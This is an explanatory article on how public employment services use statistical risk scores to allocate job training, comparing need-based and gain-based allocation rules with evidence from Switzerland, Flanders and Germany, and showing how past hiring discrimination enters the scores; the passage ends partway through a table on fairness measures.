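# Assigning unemployed people to job training by algorithm: fairness, feedback and past inequality

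## How employment services decide who gets training

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, advises them and assigns some of them to courses and other support. Since the 1990s a growing number of these agencies have used statistical profiling, in which a model built from the records of past jobseekers predicts how likely each new client is to find work. Most of the models predict long-term unemployment, which usually means twelve months or more without a break, though Belgium and Sweden set the threshold at six. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) explains that agencies want to find people at risk early because long spells out of work can leave them poorer and in worse health, and cost the welfare state a great deal.

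Only 38% of countries provide both income support and labour market programmes, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), which summarises a survey of 78 employment services by WAPES, their world association.

### What the service can offer, and how much of it works

A labour market programme is any support the employment service can assign. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) reanalyses Swiss records from 2003 that cover six kinds: vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job-search programmes, employment programmes and personality training. Other countries also offer wage subsidies, where the state pays part of a new employee's salary for a time.

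Training places are scarce because employment services are short of money and staff. In Greece, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD chapter *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. The OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) describes agencies on tight budgets that now also serve people at risk of losing their jobs and people who have stopped looking for work. Services therefore have reason to worry about what economists call deadweight, the cost of helping someone who would have found work anyway.

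An employment service also has reason to worry about which programme it buys. Zezulka and Genin summarise evaluations across OECD countries as finding small positive effects on average, with wide variation between programmes and between people. In their own Swiss estimates, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points compared with not taking part, language courses by about 5 and personality training by about 2. Job-search programmes raised the risk by about 3 points and employment programmes by about 2. These estimates come from administrative records, not an experiment, so they are reliable only if the records capture everything that influenced both which programme people entered and their risk of long-term unemployment. The Swiss records include caseworkers' own assessments of their clients, which makes this assumption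 easier to believe but does not prove it.

The supply of programmes is a problem. Most people in the Swiss data got no programme. Among those who did, job search was by far the most common, and the most effective programmes were the smallest.

### Choosing without scores

Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, describe two methods that services used long before they had statistical models, fixed rules and caseworkers' judgement. Under a fixed rule, the Flemish service aimed until October 2018 to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. A 55-year-old had worse job prospects than a young person with the same schooling but was less likely to get a caseworker's support, because the rule reflected political priorities for young people as much as need. In Germany, caseworkers use their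 own judgement. They interview each new client for about an hour and then class them as easy or hard to integrate into work.

Catalonia's employment service gives jobseekers a questionnaire and scores their answers from 0 to 139, using weights based on human intuition rather than data. A second set of rules sorts people into groups that determine their first programme. Junquera and Kern cite a 2017 evaluation in which caseworkers had changed the assigned group in 20% of cases.

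Zezulka and Genin cite studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which assigning people to programmes by human judgement did about as well as random assignment would have. In a trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated how long each new client would stay unemployed, and a model did the same from administrative data plus some extra interview questions. The caseworkers' estimates were too short on average, and they put too many people in the middle, at 150 to 200 days. The model made the same mistakes less often and was right in about 60% of cases. The trial is weak evidence, though, because its data cut off at 150 days and the researchers had to estimate all the longer durations.

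The United States was the first country to use a model to decide which unemployed people should get priority for services. In 1993 the Clinton administration required states to identify the benefit claimants most likely to exhaust their entitlement and refer them to compulsory services. That system was fully running by 1996, and an Australian one by 1998. Europe mostly followed after the 2008 financial crisis, when more people were registering as unemployed and budgets were under pressure.

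### One jobseeker, from registration to the next model

Suppose a woman of 43 loses her job in a warehouse and registers with a service that scores its clients. (She is invented, and the steps come from several countries.)

Registration opens a file. What goes into it varies a lot. The Dutch service built its first model around 20 items, cut down from 550 candidates, and collected nearly all of them through an online questionnaire about things like work experience, physical ability and motivation. The Flemish service uses more than 400 characteristics. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used linked German records and sorted them into five groups:

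- age, gender, schooling, nationality and residence
- the person's status in the six weeks before becoming unemployed
- the last job, including its wage, length and industry
- the career before that
- past dealings with the agency, such as earlier unemployment, benefits and programmes

Agency history alone produced most of the gain in prediction, and the other four groups added little. So for the woman from the warehouse, two earlier spells of unemployment probably matter more than her school certificate.

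The model turns the file into a risk score, the predicted probability that she will become long-term unemployed. The commonest kind is a logistic regression:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is one of her characteristics and each b is a weight. Software picks the weights so that the formula fits what happened to past jobseekers as closely as possible. If her weighted sum is 0.4, her score is 0.60. If one more spell of unemployment carried a weight of 0.3, it would raise her score to 0.67. The score is an estimate of how often people with files like hers stayed out of work. Some services use more flexible methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forests in Flanders and gradient boosting in Estonia, but Desiere and colleagues report British and Flemish tests in which the choice of method made little difference to accuracy.

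The weights are learned from people who were unemployed in an earlier labour market. To imitate how a real office would have to work, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained their model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015.

A score of 0.60 has no effect until someone decides how to use it. Junquera and Kern separate the profiling step, which produces the prediction, from the decision step, in which a policymaker chooses the principle for allocating places. An allocation rule links the two steps, and it can be a threshold or a ranking. Flanders sets thresholds on the predicted chance of finding work within six months: below 35% is red, 35% to just under 50% is orange, 50% to just under 65% is yellow, and 65% or above is green. People with too little data for a score are black. Counsellors give the red and black groups priority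 and see the others as capacity allows. In the original American scheme, states ranked claimants from highest to lowest risk and referred them in that order until the slots ran out. A person's group under a threshold depends only on their own file, whereas referral under a ranking also depends on who else registered and how many slots there were that month. Other rules are possible. Austria, for example, concentrates support on people in the middle.

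After scoring a jobseeker, the service produces a recommendation, and a caseworker is usually involved. In Ireland and the United States, the score automatically determines much of the timing or referral. In the Netherlands, caseworkers must invite people with poor scores to an early interview but can also give extra help to people with good ones. The score rarely determines which course someone takes. Only 34% of the services in the OECD's 2023 survey had a tool specifically for targeting programmes, so the choice between vocational training and a job-search workshop still depends largely on the caseworker and on which programmes have places.

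After a jobseeker takes a course, the employment service records whether she finds work. It can then use that record to update its prediction model. Flanders recalibrates its model automatically on recent records, while a US government audit in 2007 found that most states did not update theirs regularly. The record also becomes part of the jobseeker's own history if she returns to the service, which is common. The German data behind *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) contain 553,980 spells of unemployment among 274,515 jobseekers, about two each over six years. The record doesn't show how she would have fared without the course. If a model flags her as high-risk, the service trains her and she finds work, it's unclear whether the flag was wrong or the training worked. The Swedish service had this problem when it tried to check its own tool.

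### How accurate the scores are

Zezulka and Genin's logistic regression on the Swiss data classified about 64 to 65% of people correctly, counting everyone with a score above 0.5 as predicted to become long-term unemployed. This is only somewhat better than predicting that nobody would, which would have been correct for 56% of the women and 60% of the men, since 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed.

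Newer figures are similar or somewhat better. Junquera and Kern report accuracy between 61 and 85% for models that employment services in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands have used. They also report the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to one who did not. This measure depends less on how common long-term unemployment is. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Published models mostly fall between 0.7 and 0.8, and recent German ones between 0.75 and 0.77. The models therefore rank people much better than chance but still get many individuals wrong.

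The OECD's *OTT2* (2026), an entry in its register of AI policies, gives the Estonian tool a forecast accuracy above 98%. This figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of a forecast made once at registration, because the tool assesses people's prospects in real time and its predecessor also predicted whether people would return to unemployment. High raw accuracy is also easy to achieve when an outcome is rare. If one person in fifty returns to unemployment within some period, predicting that nobody will is right 98% of the time.

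A fairer test compares the algorithm with what a service would do without it. The Flemish prototype was right for 66% of people, compared with 58% for a simple rule-based model. Junquera and Kern also cite German and Swiss studies in which caseworkers identified considerably fewer of the people who became long-term unemployed than a model did.

### Who uses the scores, and for what

In the OECD's 2023 survey, 78% of employment services used a profiling tool, and roughly one in six used one built on machine learning. Services use the scores for quite different purposes.

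| Service | What the score predicts | What the service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders | Finding work within 6 months | Counsellors contact those with the poorest chances first |
| Netherlands | Unemployment of more than 12 months | Caseworkers interview people with poor scores early; others start with digital services |
| Ireland | Moving into work within 12 months | Sets the timing and frequency of meetings |
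| United States | Using up 26 weeks of benefit | States refer claimants to reemployment services |
| Australia | Unemployment of more than 12 months | Sets the service stream and the payments to private providers |
| Denmark | Unemployment of more than 26 weeks | Supports caseworkers, who may ignore it |
| Estonia | Finding work, and returning to unemployment | Counsellors concentrate on high-risk clients |

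The American, Australian and Danish entries describe those systems in 2019, as recorded by Desiere and colleagues. Australia replaced its scheme in 2022 with one that sends the people closest to work to online self-service, and it now plans a larger reform. Denmark is dropping its mandatory municipal job centres in a reform that began in 2026. In Germany, according to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, profiling is still up to caseworkers, and Swiss caseworkers also keep their discretion over programmes. Greece uses rules to sort people into five groups and is developing a version that relies more on data.

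Some attempts to allocate help by algorithm went badly. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) describes systems in Canada, the United States and Switzerland that tried to predict which programme would suit each person. This is harder than predicting who will stay unemployed, and all three systems closed. The Canadian one often recommended the same programme for most clients, and different versions of its model gave very different advice. Poland ran a system that sorted people into three profiles. According to an account published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the profiles often worked as barriers to particular kinds of help, and people found it difficult to get theirs changed.

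There is little evidence that profiling itself gets people back to work. Körtner and Bonoli cite one American study in which it shortened the time people spent on benefits. They also cite the Fribourg trial, where people left unemployment sooner if the model had predicted better job prospects for them than their caseworker had. Most other projects have published no effects on employment.

The woman's score of 0.60 doesn't settle whether she should get a place because her risk is high, or whether it should go to someone the course would help more. It is also unclear how much of her score reflects the way employers and agencies treated people like her in the past, and how several years of assigning places by score affect the prospects and records of people who register later.

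## Need and benefit as grounds for offering training

Someone with a risk score of 0.90 might gain nothing from a course that would greatly help someone with a score of 0.40. A service with one place left therefore needs to estimate both each person's risk and how much the course would help them, and has to decide which matters more.

### Risk and gain

Economists keep the two apart with potential outcomes, a notation that gives each person one outcome for every choice the service could make. Let Y(0) be 1 if a jobseeker would become long-term unemployed without the programme, and 0 if she wouldn't. Let Y(1) be the same thing with the programme, and let x stand for everything in her file. Then:

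- untreated risk: r₀(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)
- trained risk: r₁(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x)
- gain: g(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

P means probability, and the bar means "among people whose file is x". The untreated risk is the share of people with her file who would become long-term unemployed if none of them took the programme. The gain is the treatment effect with its sign reversed, so a positive gain means less long-term unemployment.

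The gain from training is harder to estimate than the risk without it, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without training. Researchers have to compare participants with similar non-participants, as in the Swiss estimates from 2003, and this works only if the records are complete enough. The records of the many jobseekers who get no training are a more direct guide to the risk without training.

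An ordinary risk score differs from the untreated risk because the model is trained on everyone's records, including those of people who had training. If a share p(x) of the people with file x took part, and they were otherwise like the rest, the model estimates r₀(x) − p(x)g(x), where r₀(x) is the untreated risk and g(x) is the amount by which training lowers it. For example, if the untreated risk is 60%, the course lowers it by 20 points and half the group took it, the score is 50%. Groups that the service helped effectively in the past therefore look less needy than they are. The error is small where few people took part.

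### The case for each rule

Under the highest-risk-first rule, places go to the people with the highest scores until the places run out. The best argument for this rule is the moral one that a better chance of work is worth more to someone with terrible prospects than to someone who will probably manage, so the worst off should come first even if others would gain somewhat more. Körtner and Bonoli add that discrimination by employers is a real obstacle to finding work. Because it raises the scores of people who face it, a service that follows the scores gives them more help.

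The middle-band rule gives places to people whose scores fall between two cutoffs. Its defenders argue that this is cost-effective. They say most people with low scores will find work by themselves, so training them is deadweight, while people with very high scores may have problems that a few months of training can't fix, such as poor health. If both claims are true, money does the most good in the middle band. Austria's employment service designed its profiling system on that view.

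The largest-gain rule ranks people by g(x). No other rule prevents more long-term unemployment with a fixed number of equally expensive places. If someone who would gain 5 points has a place and someone who would gain 15 doesn't, swapping them prevents more unemployment, and the service can keep swapping until no such pair is left. The drawback is that the service needs a decent estimate of each person's gain. The rule also ignores how good or bad people's prospects are, so a person with good prospects who would gain one point more gets a place ahead of a person with very bad prospects.

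Services can also combine need and benefit. Körtner and Bonoli describe a service that starts with the people most in need but offers them only programmes that would benefit them. A service could also first help people who would otherwise fall below some minimum standard.

### One place and three jobseekers

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo, who are invented, want the same training place.

| | Risk without training | Risk with training | Gain |
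|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Ben | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Cleo | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Ana gets the place under the highest-risk-first rule, and Ben gets it under the middle-band and largest-gain rules. Without any training, an average of 1.50 of the three would become long-term unemployed (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20). Training Ana lowers that to 1.45, and training Ben lowers it to 1.35. In this example, putting the worst off first therefore leaves one more person long-term unemployed, on average, for every ten places that go to someone like Ana instead of someone like Ben.

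Now suppose the course works better for Ana and lowers her risk to 60%, a gain of 20 points. The highest-risk-first rule still gives her the place, and the middle-band rule still gives it to Ben, because their untreated risks have not changed. But the largest-gain rule now favours Ana, and the expected number of long-term unemployed is 1.30 if she gets the place and 1.35 if Ben does.

The middle-band rule was efficient in the first case and wasteful in the second, and nobody could have told which from the risk scores. Anyone who defends the rule as cost-effective is claiming that training does little for people like Ana, and needs evidence for that. Someone who puts Ana first because she is worst off doesn't need that claim, but should still want to know how much the training helps her.

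### When the neediest also gain the most

The highest-risk-first rule also produces the largest total gain if the gain never falls as the untreated risk rises:

if r₀(x) > r₀(x′), then g(x) ≥ g(x′)

This is the monotonicity condition. When it holds, ranking people by risk also ranks them by gain, apart from ties, so the service doesn't need to estimate the gain. For example, if training cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, the condition holds, and the gains are 20 points for Ana, 12.5 for Ben and 5 for Cleo. If training takes the same number of points off everyone's risk, all the gains are equal, and putting the worst off first doesn't reduce the total gain.

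The condition doesn't have to hold across the whole risk range, as long as everyone above the cutoff gains at least as much as everyone below it. When places are very scarce, the cutoff is high, so the condition requires the people at the very top of the risk range to gain the most. Defenders of the middle-band rule expect the gain to drop there.

The lock-in effect is one reason to expect the condition to hold. People on a course spend less time looking for work, which sets back someone who would have found a job within weeks much more than someone who would have waited a year anyway. *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their paper on the design of allocation problems, cites evaluations in which people at high risk lost less to lock-in and also gained more in later earnings.

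The most detailed evidence comes from Flanders. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, studied about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who lost their jobs and claimed benefits between December 2014 and June 2016. They used a causal forest, a version of the random forest designed to find groups that respond differently to a programme. Over the 30 months after a programme started, short vocational training (under six months) added an average of 3.4 months of work, and longer vocational training added 1.0. Orientation training, which helps people settle on an occupation, reduced time in work by 1.4 months, probably in part because 45% of its participants went on to another programme within three months.

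These averages cover large differences between jobseekers. Cockx and colleagues sorted the jobseekers into eight groups by estimated gain and looked at how each group would have done without any programme.

| Share of jobseekers | Months of work expected without a programme (out of 30) | Months added by short vocational training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.2 |
| 16% | 18 | 1.4 |
| 18% | 17 | 2.4 |
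| 16% | 15 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 13 | 5.0 |
| 11% | 13 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 13 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 13 | 8.0 |

The gain rises as prospects get worse, as the condition requires, but only until expected work falls to 13 months. The last four groups all have 13 expected months, so they rank equally by need, although their gains range from 5 to 8 months. The condition fails for orientation training. Two of the groups with 13 expected months would gain about two months of work from it, and another would lose almost three.

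Part of the pattern in the table could be an artefact of how the gain is calculated, which is the estimated months with the programme minus the estimated months without it. If the estimate without the programme is too low for someone by chance, that person looks both needier and more responsive to training. This error is probably small, because the Flemish data include more than 56,000 people who took no programme in their first nine months.

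### Priority to immigrants in Flanders

The groups that gained most consisted mainly of recent immigrants. Short vocational training added 5.8 months of work for people born abroad and 2.1 for people born in Belgium. Gains were also larger for people who spoke less Dutch. In the group with the largest gains, 58% came from eastern EU countries, and its members averaged only seven months of recorded work in the previous ten years. Some had probably worked elsewhere, because until October 2016 people could qualify for Belgian benefits largely through jobs abroad.

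Flemish caseworkers didn't use these differences, and random assignment would have led to the same average of 16.1 months in work out of 30. Cockx and colleagues point to the service's targets for caseworkers, such as having 70% of participants in work within six months of the end of a course. A caseworker can meet such a target by choosing people who would have found work anyway.

Cockx and colleagues then simulated other ways of filling the same number of places in the same three programmes. In most simulations, each person first applied for the programme that suited them best, and a priority rule decided who got in when a programme had too many applicants.

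| How the service fills its places | Extra time in work for people whose assignment changed |
|---|---|
| Priority to people with poor Dutch | 4.4% |
| Priority to people with the most past unemployment | 6.6% |
| Priority to recent immigrants | 9.3% |
| Priority to people with the worst prospects without a programme | 9.9% |
| Priority to people with the most to lose from missing their best programme | 13.6% |
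| Simple decision tree | 15.0% |
| Swapping pairs of people until no swap helps | 19.3% |

Giving priority to the people with the worst prospects produced about half the gain of the best method. It should have come much closer if the monotonicity condition had held exactly. Even this may overstate the rule's benefit, because the simulation had already matched people to suitable programmes, which a service with only risk scores couldn't do. Giving priority to immigrants did no better because, although they gained more on average, their individual gains varied considerably. Giving priority to people with poor Dutch did worst, probably because many of them were born in Belgium and gained much less.

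The percentages aren't strictly comparable because each method changes different people's assignments. They also describe few people. Only about 6% of the jobseekers in the study were on one of the three programmes, so even the best method raised the average for everyone by 0.3 months.

The simple decision tree shows what a largest-gain rule can look like. Nobody aged 28 or under gets a place. People over 28 from eastern EU countries get vocational training, short or long depending on how much they have recently worked in Belgium. Those from anywhere else get orientation training if they speak no Dutch, and no training if they speak some. Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that selection by country of birth may be illegal or politically unacceptable, but they see an advantage in the tree because people can read it and object. The other methods may treat people differently on the same grounds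 without anyone noticing.

### How much better sorting can achieve in Switzerland

Swiss evidence on the benefits of better sorting is less encouraging. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) uses records of people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015, with one sample of 113,329 Swiss citizens and permanent residents and another of 34,229 temporary residents. More than half of them entered a programme within six months. The largest programme was a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the income of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their benefits.

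In the main sample, the wage subsidy added 0.74 months of work in the third year after it started. Basic courses, such as training in how to apply for jobs, reduced participants' work by 0.13 months, and training courses and employment programmes had no clear effect. In the estimates from 2003 records, vocational training and computer courses did best. The years, outcomes and groupings of programmes differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But a service that learns its largest-gain rule from old records can't assume the same courses still work.

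Mascolo and colleagues then looked for policies that would maximise the policy value, the average outcome if everyone followed the rule. In potential-outcome notation it is Q(π) = E[Y(π(V))], where V is the set of characteristics that the rule may use, π(V) is the programme that the rule assigns to a person with those characteristics, and Y is now the number of months in work in the third year. They compared the caseworkers' actual choices with several alternatives for the main sample:

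| Assignment | Months in work in year three |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same number of places | 9.02 |
| Caseworkers' choices | 9.04 |
| Simple decision tree, no more places than now | 9.07 |
| Each person's best programme, no more places than now | 9.15 |
| Simple decision tree, twice as many wage subsidies | 9.24 |
| Simple decision tree, no limit on places | 9.52 |

With the existing places, the simple tree added 0.03 months, which is less than a day. For temporary residents it did slightly worse than the caseworkers, with 7.95 months against 7.99. However, the tree got about the same results as the caseworkers with far fewer people in programmes. It left 67% of the main sample without a programme, compared with 43% under the caseworkers, and assigned nobody to basic courses.

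Without a limit on places, the tree gave everyone a wage subsidy. That result deserves less trust than the others because the estimates assume that one person's programme doesn't affect anyone else's chances. Mascolo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the programmes are small compared with the labour market. But if every unemployed person had a subsidy, employers might start to count on it, and people without one might lose out. Mascolo and colleagues recommend a gradual expansion for similar reasons.

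The Swiss evidence on whether the neediest people gain most is mixed. Among citizens and permanent residents, people with high past earnings or nearly unbroken employment gained least from the wage subsidy, and people from outside the EU gained most, even after the researchers balanced the groups on education and other characteristics. Among temporary residents, better-educated people gained more from the subsidy. Among permanent residents, the group that gained most from training courses was well educated and younger than the group that gained least. Education and past earnings are only rough stand-ins for untreated risk, but these results suggest that the answer depends on the programme and on who is taking it.

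Largest-gain rules also have a practical problem, which Körtner and Bonoli describe. To have enough participants to estimate an effect, researchers have to group courses into categories such as "computer training". The estimate for a category may not help a caseworker much in choosing a particular course.

### Putting inequality into the objective

A largest-gain rule can widen inequality. If the people who respond best to training were already better placed, the average improves while the gap grows. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, deal with this by changing what the service maximises. Outcome-based matching means predicting each person's outcome under every available programme and choosing the assignments with the best total. Körtner and Bach apply a prioritarian transformation, one that gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off.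 In general form, the service chooses a programme dᵢ for each person i so as to

maximise Σᵢ f(ŷᵢ(dᵢ)), within the places available in each programme

where ŷᵢ(d) is the predicted outcome of person i in programme d. The function f rises with the outcome but flattens out, so the same improvement counts for more at the bottom than at the top. The function that welfare economists commonly use for this is

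f(y) = y^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln y when γ = 1

The number γ sets how much weight the service gives to inequality. When γ = 0, the function equals y and the service maximises the total.

In the first version of the example, where y is the chance of avoiding long-term unemployment, training raises Ana's y from 0.20 to 0.25 and Ben's from 0.50 to 0.65. At γ = 0, Ben's improvement counts three times as much as Ana's, 0.15 against 0.05. At γ = 1 it counts only slightly more, 0.26 against 0.22, and at γ = 2 Ana's counts more than twice as much as his, 1.00 against 0.46. The place goes to Ben if γ is below about 1.2 and to Ana if it is higher.

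The choice of γ is political, and the formula doesn't settle it. The method's merit is that it expresses this choice as one number that people can argue about. Even with a very high γ, the method differs from the highest-risk-first rule, because a person whom the programme wouldn't help adds nothing to the sum and so never takes a place from someone it would help.

Zambrano (2024), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, uses a related measure, the egalitarian equivalent. This is the outcome that, if everyone had it, the evaluator would judge as good as the actual unequal distribution. With γ = 2, Ana, Ben and Cleo's chances without training of 20%, 50% and 80% are only as good as a 36% chance for each, although their average is 50%.

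Other methods constrain who gets which programme. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, distinguish action fairness, where the chance of each programme doesn't depend on a characteristic such as gender, from value fairness, which concerns how equal the resulting outcomes are. The two can conflict. If every group has the same access to training and gains equally from it, any gap between them remains, and closing it may require giving one group more places. Bearth and colleagues imposed action fairness on Swiss assignments and found that it reduced average employment only slightly. Some individuals gained or lost places, mostly among people with a weaker position in the labour market.

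### More places or better predictions

A service with some extra money can pay for more places or for a better model. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo set out a way to compare the two in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. Let α be the share of jobseekers whom the service can prioritise, and β the share it counts as worst off. Let R² be the share of the variation in unemployment duration that the model explains, from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. The value V of the system is the share of the worst off whom it reaches. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, then

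V(α, β, R²) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cutoff on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both cutoffs, meaning they are among the worst off and the model also places them there. Dividing by β gives the share of the worst off whom the service reaches.

The prediction-access ratio then compares an increase of Δ in capacity with an increase of Δ in R²:

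ratio = [V(α+Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R²+Δ) − V(α, β, R²)]

If the ratio is 2, the extra places reach twice as many additional people as the better model does, so they are the better purchase if they cost less than twice as much. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo proved that for small improvements the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and the service has no more places than there are worst-off people. Better prediction reaches more additional people than extra places when the model explains almost nothing, because any information then helps, or when the model is almost perfect and the number of places matches the number of people in need.

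In German data, the typical service fell in the range where adding places matters more. The model had an R² of 0.15, and about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the service would have reached 28% of the people at highest risk, and with places for 25% it would have reached 56%. Reaching three quarters of them would have required places for about 40% of jobseekers, because the model ranked so many lower-risk people above those at highest risk. Replacing the model with a small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lowered the share reached by only 1 to 8%, which a service could make up for with a few more places.

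The 2026 work by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues expresses similar German results as numbers of people. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, 150 are at high risk and the service has 100 places. Random assignment would reach 15 of the 150, the model reached 42, and perfect prediction would reach 100. Prediction could therefore improve a lot in principle, but this is hard to achieve with administrative records that services already use in full.

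They also worked through a choice an office might face. About 3% of the jobseekers were over 35 and had no information on file about their last job. A caseworker could interview each of them for an hour to improve the predictions about them, or use the time to prioritise more people, at an assumed four hours each. Interviewing would be the better use of time only if it cut the typical prediction error for this group by at least 20%. A cut of 17% would already make the group as predictable as everyone else, so the interviews would have to make the hardest cases easier to predict than average. Interviewing only the people close to the cutoff makes more sense, because new information is most likely to change the decision for them. A cut of less than 5% would be enough in that case.

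All these calculations count a place given to a high-risk person as a success, whether or not it helps. They also assume that a place never harms the other people who get one. The lock-in effect makes that doubtful, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues dropped the assumption in a further simulation. Let b be the benefit to someone at high risk and h the harm to someone who would soon have found work. If the chance that a person is at high risk is q, a place for that person is worth qb − (1−q)h on average, which is positive only if q exceeds h/(b+h). When the harm is twice the benefit, q has to be above two thirds. The 100 places assigned by the model that found 42 high-risk people would do good on average only if the harm were less than about 0.7 times the benefit.

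The simulation had places for only 1% of jobseekers. As the harm to people who were not at high risk grew, extra places became less valuable and eventually made things worse, while better prediction became more valuable. When the harm was twice the benefit, cutting the typical prediction error by 4% did as much good as halving the harm. Even this version assumes that people at high risk gain and the others lose, which is a crude form of monotonicity.

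The Swiss and Flemish simulations avoid that assumption because they count months in work. In Switzerland, doubling the number of wage subsidies added 0.2 months per person, compared with 0.03 from a better tree. In Flanders, giving nearly everyone short vocational training would add 3.3 months, about ten times as much as the best reassignment of existing places. But it would take about 46 times as many places in that programme, and Cockx and colleagues had no data on what a place costs. A smaller change was to turn all the existing places into short vocational training and assign them with a simple tree. This raised average employment to 16.5 months, slightly more than the best sorting of people among the three programmes.

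## How past inequality enters the scores

All of these rules depend on what a model has learned from past jobseekers. Employers and employment services treated some of them worse than others, and the effects remain in the records. A score can therefore pass past inequality on to new jobseekers even if the service means well and its software works properly.

### Four sources of inequality in the data

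Unequal hiring is the most obvious source. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) cites experimental evidence that employers treat applicants differently because of gender or ethnic origin. Some employers are prejudiced, and others judge individuals by what they assume about the group. The records show only how long each person stayed out of work, not why. Suppose two equally qualified people each send ten applications. The first has a 10% chance of getting each job, and the second has a 7% chance because some employers reject applicants with foreign names. The chance that all ten applications fail is 0.9¹⁰ = 35% for the first person and 0.93¹⁰ = 48% for the second. A model that learns from thousands of such cases will give people who face this penalty a higher risk score, and the score will be accurate. The longer spell of unemployment also goes on the person's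 file and can raise their next score.

Past inequality also enters the scores through unequal access to good programmes. Effective training in the past lowers the scores of the groups that had it, so groups that missed out look harder to place. Suppose the risk without training is 60% for both men and women, and a course lowers it by 20 percentage points. If half the men but only a tenth of the women took the course, the model scores the men at 50% and the women at 58%.

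A model can also use people's past programme attendance as an input. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents AMAS, a scoring system that the Austrian employment service, AMS, announced in October 2018. Its formula gives a young Austrian man with steady past work and one earlier registration a 68% chance of finding work soon. If the service also sent him on a support programme in the previous four years, his chance is 54%. The programme itself probably didn't reduce his chances that much. Caseworkers may well have picked people who were already struggling, in which case the lower figure partly reflects their judgement. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) adds that these predictions rest on the assumption that caseworkers will keep assigning programmes as they did before.

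Some groups also have less complete records. AMAS makes its best estimates for people with no gaps in their Austrian social insurance records over the previous four years. Holl and colleagues built separate models for young people, migrants and people with broken careers, and describe the resulting estimates as only partially valid. A gap could mean that someone had no job, worked abroad or had not yet entered the labour market, and the model can't distinguish between these cases.

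The last source is the choice of what to predict. AMAS counts 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months as a success, regardless of what the job pays or how soon it ends. Someone who moves between short contracts can therefore be rated as having good job prospects every time she registers. The time limit also affects who counts as high-risk. A group whose members typically need eight months to find work is high-risk under the Flemish six-month definition but not under the usual twelve-month one.

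### Measures of fairness

Researchers compare groups with several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same scores. In an invented example, the model gives 100 native-born and 100 foreign-born jobseekers a score of either 0.8 or 0.2 each, and the service flags everyone with 0.8 as high-risk. Ŷ = 1 means the service flags a person, Y = 1 means the person becomes long-term unemployed, S is the score and A is the group.

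Statistical parity holds if the service flags the same share of each group, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is equal across groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Foreign-born | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The flags clearly fail the test of statistical parity. But that test ignores what happens to people afterwards, so it's a poor goal when one group has worse prospects and needs more help. It can also hide gaps within groups. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the shortlists that Barcelona's municipal employment agency drew up for employers from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 79% of the men's rate.

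Among people who became long-term unemployed, equal opportunity requires the model to flag the same share in each group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is equal across groups. This share is the true positive rate, and the share the model misses is the false negative rate.

| Became long-term unemployed | Flagged | Missed | True positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born (32) | 16 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
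| Foreign-born (50) | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), is the share flagged among people in a given group who found work in time.

| Found work in time | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born (68) | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Foreign-born (50) | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Scores are calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = s in each group, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 become long-term unemployed, whichever group they belong to.

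| | Score 0.8: became long-term unemployed | Score 0.2: became long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
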